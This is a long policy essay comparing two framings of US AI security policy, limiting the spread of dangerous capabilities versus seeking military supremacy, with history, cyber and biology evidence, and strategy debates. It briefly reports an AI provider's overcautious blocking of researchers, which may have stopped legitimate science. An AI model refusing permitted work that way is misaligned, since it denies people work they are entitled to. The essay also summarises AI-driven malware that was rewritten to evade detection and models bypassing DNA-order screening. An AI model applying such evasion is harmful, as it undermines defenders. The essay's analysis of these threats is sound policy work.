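# Limiting the Spread of Dangerous AI or Seeking Military Supremacy: Two Framings of US National-Security Policy

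## What are the two framings, and what does each ask the government to do?

American officials treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security for two reasons. AI systems that can find flaws in software or guide laboratory work may let a small group do damage that once took the resources of a state. AI may also give the leading country stronger armed forces, better intelligence and a richer economy than its rivals. People who worry mainly about small groups want the government to keep dangerous capabilities out of most hands, while those who focus on competition between countries want the United States to gain and keep the lead. Both camps talk about "national security" and often support the same measures, so their arguments are easily mistaken for one.

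In the nonproliferation framing, the first aim of AI security policy is to limit who can obtain destructive capabilities. The term comes from nuclear policy, where proliferation means the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The typical worry is that rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal groups or weak hostile states, could use dangerous AI that they could not build themselves. The political scientist James Fearon comes close to this view in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He doubts that even AI of human level or above would let one nuclear power safely disarm another, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual attack. He is more worried that individuals and small groups will use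 AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

In the supremacy framing, the government's first aim is a lasting US military and strategic lead in AI over rivals. The worry is a peer rival, meaning a state that can build the most advanced AI itself, which in practice means China. The second Trump administration wrote in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power", a line quoted in *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In a March 2026 document, the White House asked Congress to stop states from passing laws that conflict with a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". It also urged Congress to speed up permits for data centres and their power supply and to create no new federal body to regulate AI. The historian Niall Ferguson, who reports these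 requests in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), criticises the policy and wants an arms-control agreement with China.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running vast amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Those numbers, called the model weights, form a very large computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and remove its safeguards. To train and run models, developers also need compute, meaning specialised chips and computing time. Chips are physical goods, so a customs officer can, at least in principle, stop a crate of them, which is much harder to do with an idea or a file.

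Most frontier AI companies keep their models' weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet. The company can then refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer permanently loses that control because it cannot recall the copies. Even when the weights are kept private, a rival can benefit from a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. It may need only a large number of ordinary customer accounts to collect them.

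In the U.S. Code's chapter *Export Control Reform*, Congress defines a dual-use item as one with civilian applications as well as "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending an item or technology to foreign destinations or persons. Legally, "export" also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so an engineer in California can make an export by showing controlled code to a foreign colleague in the same office.

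AI is unusually dual-use. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast it with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs plants that outsiders can observe. They argue that civilian and military AI often function the same way, and that an inspector would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

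### The two aims side by side

| | Nonproliferation framing | Supremacy framing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor feared | Rogue actors | A peer rival, in practice China |
| Harm feared | Mass-casualty or crippling attacks with the help of AI | Defeat in war, or coercion by a stronger power |
| Measure of success | How few people can obtain capabilities above a given level of danger | How far American systems, and the forces that use them, are ahead of the rival's |
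| How a rival's progress looks | Dangerous if its models leak or it publishes them; a careful rival is a possible partner | A loss in itself, however well the rival guards its models |
| Favoured tools | Security for weights, checks on users, limits on publishing the most dangerous models, agreements among suppliers, resilience | Export controls on chips, fast construction of data centres, military adoption, protection against theft and distillation |

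Resilience, in the last row, is society's ability to withstand misuse through measures such as patched software, screening of DNA orders and medical countermeasures.

The military-supremacy framing measures success by the US lead over its rivals, which is relative. If American and Chinese models improve by the same amount, the lead has not changed. The framing concerned with limiting spread measures success by the danger to the public, which is closer to an absolute quantity. A model that can walk a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous two years later, when it is no longer a frontier model and many more people can run something like it, unless defences have improved.

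If a Chinese company trained a model equal to the best American one, guarded the weights well and refused dangerous requests, this would be a serious defeat under the supremacy framing, but little would have gone wrong under the nonproliferation framing. If China instead fell two years behind, and a criminal gang copied an American model and stripped out its safeguards, the American lead would be as large as ever, but criminals would have a dangerous model, which is what supporters of nonproliferation most want to prevent.

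### Both ideas in American law and practice

Both ideas predate AI. In 1939 and 1940 physicists in the United States, many of them refugees from Europe, feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and Leo Szilard pressed his colleagues to hold back their papers on nuclear fission. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, dropped it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of atomic secrecy, suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

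After the war, Congress wrote secrecy into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act made a new civilian commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could produce enough for a bomb. It forbade the commission to supply such material to any foreign government, and it barred the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed. These restrictions applied even to Britain and Canada, which had contributed technology and people to the wartime project. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the rift with Britain that followed. The Act also authorised the commission to go on making bombs, with the President's consent renewed at least once a year.

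In 1946 the United States did not have to choose between nonproliferation and supremacy. It was the only country with the bomb, so any spread would also have reduced its lead, and one set of rules served both purposes. The safeguards clause remains in law many decades after that monopoly ended. The U.S. Code still bars the exchange of restricted atomic data with other nations until such safeguards exist, though it now allows exceptions.

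After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the two aims required different institutions. That year the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the communist bloc. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces CoCom's purpose to a military decision. The NATO allies could not match the Warsaw Pact's troop numbers and did not wish to, so they relied on better technology as a "force multiplier", which worked only while the other side lacked that technology. CoCom mainly sought to prevent or delay improvements in the armed forces of the Warsaw Pact and China.

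CoCom had no treaty and made decisions unanimously. It kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for Congress, members argued about the industrial goods but rarely about weapons or reactors. By one estimate in that study, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976 as European governments pressed for more trade. The United States wanted the strictest embargo of any member but also filed about half of all requests for exceptions, partly because its firms led the world in computers and wanted to sell them.

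Countries formed the supplier groups in response to particular weapons. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then authorised secret talks among the countries that exported nuclear equipment. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how those talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had the Soviet Union among its seven founding members. The suppliers wanted to close a gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which did not stop exporters from selling sensitive technology to countries without the bomb. Their 1975 guidelines called for restraint in such sales and included a "trigger list" of goods that a buyer could have only under international safeguards.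 French diplomats worried from the start that the group would look like a cartel of nuclear "haves", and other governments have made that complaint ever since.

The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. In 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Fifteen countries met in Brussels the next year to align their export rules, and the group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. Its members are concerned about terrorists as well as states, and on its website the group cites the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground alongside Iraq's use of gas.

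### Denying strength and denying a weapon

CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both controlled nuclear goods but had little else in common, as a footnote by the National Academies panel shows. The suppliers' trigger list restricted sales to countries without nuclear weapons, while CoCom's atomic list restricted sales to the communist bloc, whose leading member, the Soviet Union, already had thousands of nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union helped set the suppliers' restrictions in London while being subject to the restrictions CoCom set in Paris.

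Controls meant to limit a rival's general strength tend to spread across the economy, because almost any advanced industry adds something to military power. One of CoCom's criteria covered any technology in which the Communist bloc was so deficient that it could not close the gap in time during a war. Selling only to peaceful buyers only partly addresses this concern, since a better civilian computer industry also makes a rival stronger. Governments choose the target on political grounds. In 1985, at American request, CoCom eased its technical limits on goods sold to China but kept its limits on the same goods for the Soviet Union. The controls need to include only the allies who make the goods. An embargo succeeds if it keeps a rival some years behind, provided that the countries imposing it keep advancing.

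A control on a weapon can be much narrower. Around 1990 the Australia Group worked with a core list of 11 chemicals and a warning list of 39 more. Buyers with peaceful purposes can get many of the listed goods if they accept conditions. This type of control needs the cooperation of everyone who sells the item, since a determined buyer needs only one willing seller. The National Academies panel therefore considered Soviet participation critical and wanted China to take part too, though it admitted that some potential suppliers were themselves targets of existing controls. It also warned against requiring licenses for a broad range of goods to many destinations, partly because officials who must check everything will check each sale less carefully.

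An advanced AI chip fits neither pattern well, because it adds to a country's general strength and can also run a model that helps someone make a particular weapon. A licensing officer who refuses to allow its export to China may do so for either reason, or both, and the reason affects how long the refusal should last and what China could do to end it.

### Why real positions are mixed

The two framings are simplified to make the difference between them clear. Very few people hold either in pure form, and American law includes both. In the U.S. Code, Congress sets a policy of restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's "military potential" to the detriment of US security. The next section lists nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and foreign military and intelligence services as concerns of the same export-control system. In 1991, a National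 Academies panel drew up goals for export controls, listing a "qualitative edge" for American forces first and the denial of goods to terrorists third.

Officials mix their motives in the same way. A State Department paper of July 1974, published by the National Security Archive, argued against the spread of the bomb because it would make nuclear war more likely and because "even subnational groups" might threaten the United States. The paper also objected that new nuclear powers would feel more independent, "diminishing American influence". President Trump talks mainly about the US lead in AI, but he has also accepted a mild check on what reaches the public. In May 2026 he put off an order on voluntary federal review of advanced AI models before their release, telling reporters that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that. According to Ferguson, he signed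 a weaker version on 2 June, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

Some positions fit neither framing. Lonergan and Jensen, writing for CSIS, argue for a strategy of restraint, in which a Chinese advance matters only if the gap grows large enough to threaten the United States' own security. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees the race itself as a danger because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety.

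Because people and administrations mix the two aims so much, it is more useful to compare the aims one decision at a time than to sort people or administrations into camps. Suppose a company wants the government's help to stop foreign spies from copying its model weights. Helping would serve both aims, since a thief could pass the weights on to anyone and a rival would get for free what the company had spent a great deal to develop. Suppose instead that American researchers find a cheap way to make any model refuse to help with pathogens. An official who cared most about limiting the spread of weapons would want Chinese developers to have it at once, because a terrorist can use a Chinese model as well as an American one. One who cared most about the American lead would first want to know what else Chinese engineers could learn from the method, and might decide not to share it.

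## Why limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities?

The case for keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities out of most hands has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI lowers the skill that a person needs to do harm on a large scale.
2. A few of the many people who gain this ability will want to use it.
3. In some fields attackers benefit from AI before defenders can catch up.
4. The threat of punishment does little to stop attackers whom nobody can identify, or who do not care what happens to them.
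5. The government therefore has to limit access to the capability itself.

Supporters worry about wider access to dangerous AI capabilities even though nearly everyone who gets it is harmless, largely because more access makes it likelier that someone willing to do harm will be able to. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass-casualty attack if they knew how. If 30,000 people know how, there is about a 3 percent chance that any of them is willing. If 30 million people learn how from AI, about 30 of them will be willing. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that skilled people are as likely to be willing as anyone else.

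The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by builders of the first atomic bombs, also treats risk as a product. Its *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, where threat covers both what people want to do and what they can do. Limiting access reduces threat, while resilience reduces vulnerability and consequence. The federation recommends both, including delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, funded the work.

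### Does AI lower the skill needed for cyberattacks?

To break into a computer system, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous for general release and gave only to selected organisations. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own, and chained several flaws together into more sophisticated attacks.

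The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on short hacking puzzles and on longer, multi-step attacks on a simulated network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported continued progress on the puzzles and a significant improvement on the long attacks. But as the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out, the institute could not determine whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

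Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI checked each claim separately against public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index and plotted successive models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because they were looking at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests.

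It is less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so people were searching much harder. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

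For anyone who wants to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, AI's ability to write exploits is more worrying than its ability to find flaws. After a software company publishes a fix, the flaw remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed it, so an attacker with an AI that writes exploits well may not need to find a new flaw. Epoch AI expects that if capabilities like these became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

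Criminals and spies have also benefited from weaker models that anyone could buy access to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A political activist using stolen access keys, several criminals and a Russian espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic believes these campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

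Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. They scored each account on how much AI was helping it do harm, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The users' own technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28), as one would expect if AI were making up for missing skill. But Anthropic chose accounts it had plenty of detail on, designed the score itself and used its own model to grade the users' skill. It also has a commercial interest in seeming both powerful and careful, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Even so, Anthropic's case histories and the independent tests both indicate that less skilled attackers can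 now do more.

### Does AI help novices in biology?

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work, as one of the researchers who later tested this explains in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, run for the research organisation Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the companies' safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants could spend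 up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and were taught only safety and how to use AI.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. The difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* mentions that many experts had predicted a larger effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

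So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, despite its null result. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. The trial therefore suggests that a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

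AI makes novices much more accurate on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of questions and tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

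Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing a thing and find hard to write down, is the usual explanation for why AI helped so much at the computer and so little at the bench. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that bad advice was also to blame, based on the Active Site participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, which made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people tried a combination and method that could have worked, and the 12 who finished were 41 percent of that group.

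Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more benefit. That is reasonable, but forecasters have been misled by better model answers before, and only another trial with people in a laboratory can test the prediction.

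Researchers disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people lump easy skills together with hard ones. A beginner can learn to measure and transfer small volumes of liquid in days with supervision or weeks without, while diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They believe that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which American universities already teach to many students (about 131,500 people took degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022). The low completion rate in the Active Site trial is some evidence against them, although eight weeks is a short time for a determined person. Their argument also weakens the case against AI. If so many people already have the skills, something else must explain why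 biological attacks are so rare, perhaps that few people want to carry them out. Teaching the skills to more people would then add less danger than it seems.

People with some training may be a bigger concern than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) suggests that users with a basic university education in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. It also cites tests in which AI agents beat the typical expert at designing DNA fragments and evading DNA-order screening. The specialised models that biologists use to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations have advanced less dramatically. Experts consulted for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* described the period as one of refinement, and the models still struggled to predict how mutations affect viruses.

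There is little newer evidence on novices. Before releasing its model Beam in November 2026, the developer Reflection ran a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how much Beam and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped them, because a release decision depends on how much a new model adds to what attackers can already use. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to produce statistically significant results. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

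The claim that AI lowers the skill needed for mass harm is well supported for the thinking and planning parts of biology but unproven for laboratory work. The best laboratory evidence concerns models more than a year old, so its null result does not establish whether current models would lower the skill needed for that work.

### Who wants to do harm, and can anyone deter them?

The 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo showed that some groups want to kill at random. It is harder to tell how many such people are using AI. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that might have helped someone develop weapons. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, these cases involved researchers rather than the untrained loners of the usual scenario. Their purposes were often unclear, because work on a vaccine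 can look much like work on a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The company chose to be overly cautious and blocked the researchers, so it may have stopped some legitimate science.

Intent was plainer in the conventional-weapons cases. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports three attempts in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen to use Claude on software for designing or developing weapons such as missiles, armed drones and bombs. The Yemeni users were apparently the Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supports. Of the users in the report, they are the closest to the rogue actor that advocates of limits have in mind.

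Deterrence requires an attacker who can be found and who has something to lose. A government usually has territory, armed forces and leaders who want to survive, while a person who expects to die in the attack has none of these. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but will mostly fail against a state programme, which other states have to deter instead.

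AI may weaken deterrence further by making attackers harder to identify. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated cyberattack as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable clue, since lone individuals can run the same kind of operation. A government that cannot tell whether a gang or a foreign intelligence service attacked it does not know whom to threaten. Still, the premise that rogue actors cannot be deterred is too sweeping if it covers all of them. Most criminals want to keep their money and stay out of prison, so arrests and seizures have some effect on them. The premise applies best to the very few people who want to cause mass death and are willing to die themselves.

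### Does attack outpace defence?

AI helps defenders too, and the spike in recorded software flaws in spring 2026 came largely from companies looking for flaws to fix. A company can examine its own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and can get a new model before the public does. But it must then write a fix, test it and wait for customers to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

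The Russian operation that Anthropic stopped shows how AI can speed up attackers' work. Security companies catch malicious software by recognising features they have seen before, and each new detection used to slow attackers down. In this operation, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and rewrote any that had been detected until they passed unnoticed. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, a capable attacker can now get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

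Biological defence is slower still, because a government has to develop, manufacture and deliver a vaccine while people are already falling ill. The slowness of defence is the best reason to restrict a capability even when everyone expects it to spread eventually, since a delay is worth having if defenders use the time.

The four premises alone do not establish that governments should limit access. That conclusion also requires that limits work for long enough to be useful, and that they hinder defenders and scientists no more than attackers. Limits can apply to chips, to model weights or to what a model will help with, the three places that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to guard. People can get around all of these limits to some degree. Criminals in Anthropic's report used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Some developers of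 specialised biology models withhold part of the design to prevent misuse, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such models from what their developers publish. If they can, withholding the design will offer much less protection.

### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

Advocates of limits often point to nuclear weapons as a precedent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested a body like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

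People who want the United States to race also cite the history of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Supporters of racing point to how the United States built the bomb, while supporters of limiting the spread of dangerous AI point to how it tried to stop everyone else from building one, so the analogy alone is not enough to choose between the two framings.

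Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the power of single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But a launch order kills directly, while a released model does its damage later, when other people misuse it on a large scale. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a *Foreign Affairs* article she quotes, says there is no nuclear equivalent to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Although Gibbons criticizes the analogy, she still wants policy to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

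AI is harder to control than nuclear material. Unlike the fissionable material of 1946, today's frontier models belong to private companies that make money by selling access to them. Because AI also has so many uses, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls AI policy based on the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed". Uranium is scarce and hard to enrich, so inspectors can count it, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes or hours.

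Other scholars still find the comparison useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can inform policy despite the differences. One lesson LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* is that governing the technology at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. The critics have a strong case against copying nuclear institutions, but they have not refuted the argument for limits, because none of its premises depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons.

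### Are chemical and biological controls a better model?

Supporters of limits can reply that critics compare AI to the wrong weapon, and that it has more in common with the chemicals and germs that can be made into weapons. Private companies make and sell most of these chemicals, and the same ingredient may go into a pesticide or a nerve agent. The Australia Group already accommodates this by allowing sales under certain conditions. International inspectors have also visited privately owned factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, so private ownership and general use do not rule out control.

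The reply is much weaker for publicly released models. A group that runs out of a chemical has to buy more, which gives a seller another chance to become suspicious. A company that keeps its model weights private gets a similar chance with every request, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model never has to go back to the supplier. Officials also cannot easily write a list of forbidden items, because the knowledge that would help a weapon maker is mixed in the model with the biology that doctors and students need.

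Chemical and biological controls are therefore a better guide than nuclear ones for models that companies keep on their own machines, and for biological threats in general. Even a person with excellent AI advice must still obtain DNA, cells and equipment to make a biological weapon. These controls are little help with cyberattacks, which need no special materials, yet the evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers is strongest for cyberattacks.

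## Why seek a military and strategic lead in AI?

Limits on access may keep a dangerous model from a criminal gang, but they do little to stop a country that can build one itself. People who worry mainly about China therefore want the United States to stay ahead, though they disagree about what a lead would achieve. Some expect it to end the contest permanently. Others want a steady edge in weapons, intelligence and cyber operations, like the one CoCom export controls protected during the Cold War. Still others want democracies to lead so they can set the rules for everyone's AI. These arguments depend on different claims about the technology, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

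### A lead that ends the contest

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive lead in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman 2024). The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only superpower.

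The argument is that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will help build better AI, which will speed up the research again. A country that was a few months ahead when this began could soon be far ahead, and it would then apply its superintelligence to military problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the feats that analysts fear most, such as finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or building an impenetrable missile defence.

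Katzke and Futerman point out that the lead would be decisive only if two things were true. The jump in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. The winner would also have to be able to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. Otherwise, even a much weaker China could threaten to destroy American cities.

Both conditions are doubtful. Fearon, as described earlier, doubts that even very advanced AI could safely disarm a nuclear power. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson doubt the sudden jump. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), they argue that self-improving AI would give a lasting lead only if its growth were exponential, and that most technologies run into diminishing returns. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and rivals to catch up once their own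 systems start improving themselves.

A sudden advantage could also arise without superintelligence. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes military moves that look attractive for several steps and turn out badly only later. Suppose rerouting an army's supplies leads to disaster at the tenth step. If the army's planning software looks only nine steps ahead, it will fall into a trap that an opponent who can see eleven steps ahead can set. A little more computing power would make a great difference at that threshold, though it might make almost none elsewhere. Such an advantage could win a battle or a campaign, which is much less than Aschenbrenner had in mind.

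### A steady edge in weapons, intelligence and cyber operations

The armed forces have a plan that does not depend on superintelligence. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, sent its leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told them to build an "AI-first" force and described military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future". He wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not written into law.

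Hegseth also set up seven projects that show roughly where he expects the advantage to come from. In one, elite units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another develops AI agents to help commanders with tasks ranging from campaign planning to striking targets. A third is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Others cover simulation, deterrence and office work, and one gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

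Hegseth openly accepts that moving fast carries risks. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to reliably do what the people responsible for it intend. He gave no estimate of either risk.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that a modest lead could matter because a government can field a new AI capability within weeks, whether for choosing targets, coordinating drone swarms or finding software flaws. If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been first to get a tool for breaking into American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

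Better AI may also help a country learn what its rivals want to hide. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as a cabinet's war plans, from secrets about the physical world, such as a trick in a weapon's design. AI might infer secrets about people from patterns in officials' behavior. It might rediscover secrets about the physical world independently, leaving the rival no theft to detect. Outside researchers similarly worked out public-key cryptography years after British intelligence had secretly discovered it.

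This version of the argument has support in both parties. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, calls technology "the central front in U.S.-Chinese competition" in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Tech High Ground* (2026). This version also makes the fewest assumptions, because even a small lead that has to be won again every year can be useful.

It is less clear that such an edge would prevent a war. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but a government can be deterred only by strength it knows about. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win.

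### A worked case: finding submarines

The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Their value depends on concealment, because an enemy that cannot find them cannot destroy them in a surprise attack and has to expect retaliation.

Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. Scientists would then make a hundred years' worth of progress at the old rate between 2030 and 2040, and a navy in 2040 could have detectors otherwise not expected before 2130. Before the last of the twelve submarines had even gone on its first deployment, the science of finding it would be fifty years beyond what its designers could have expected at the end of its service life.

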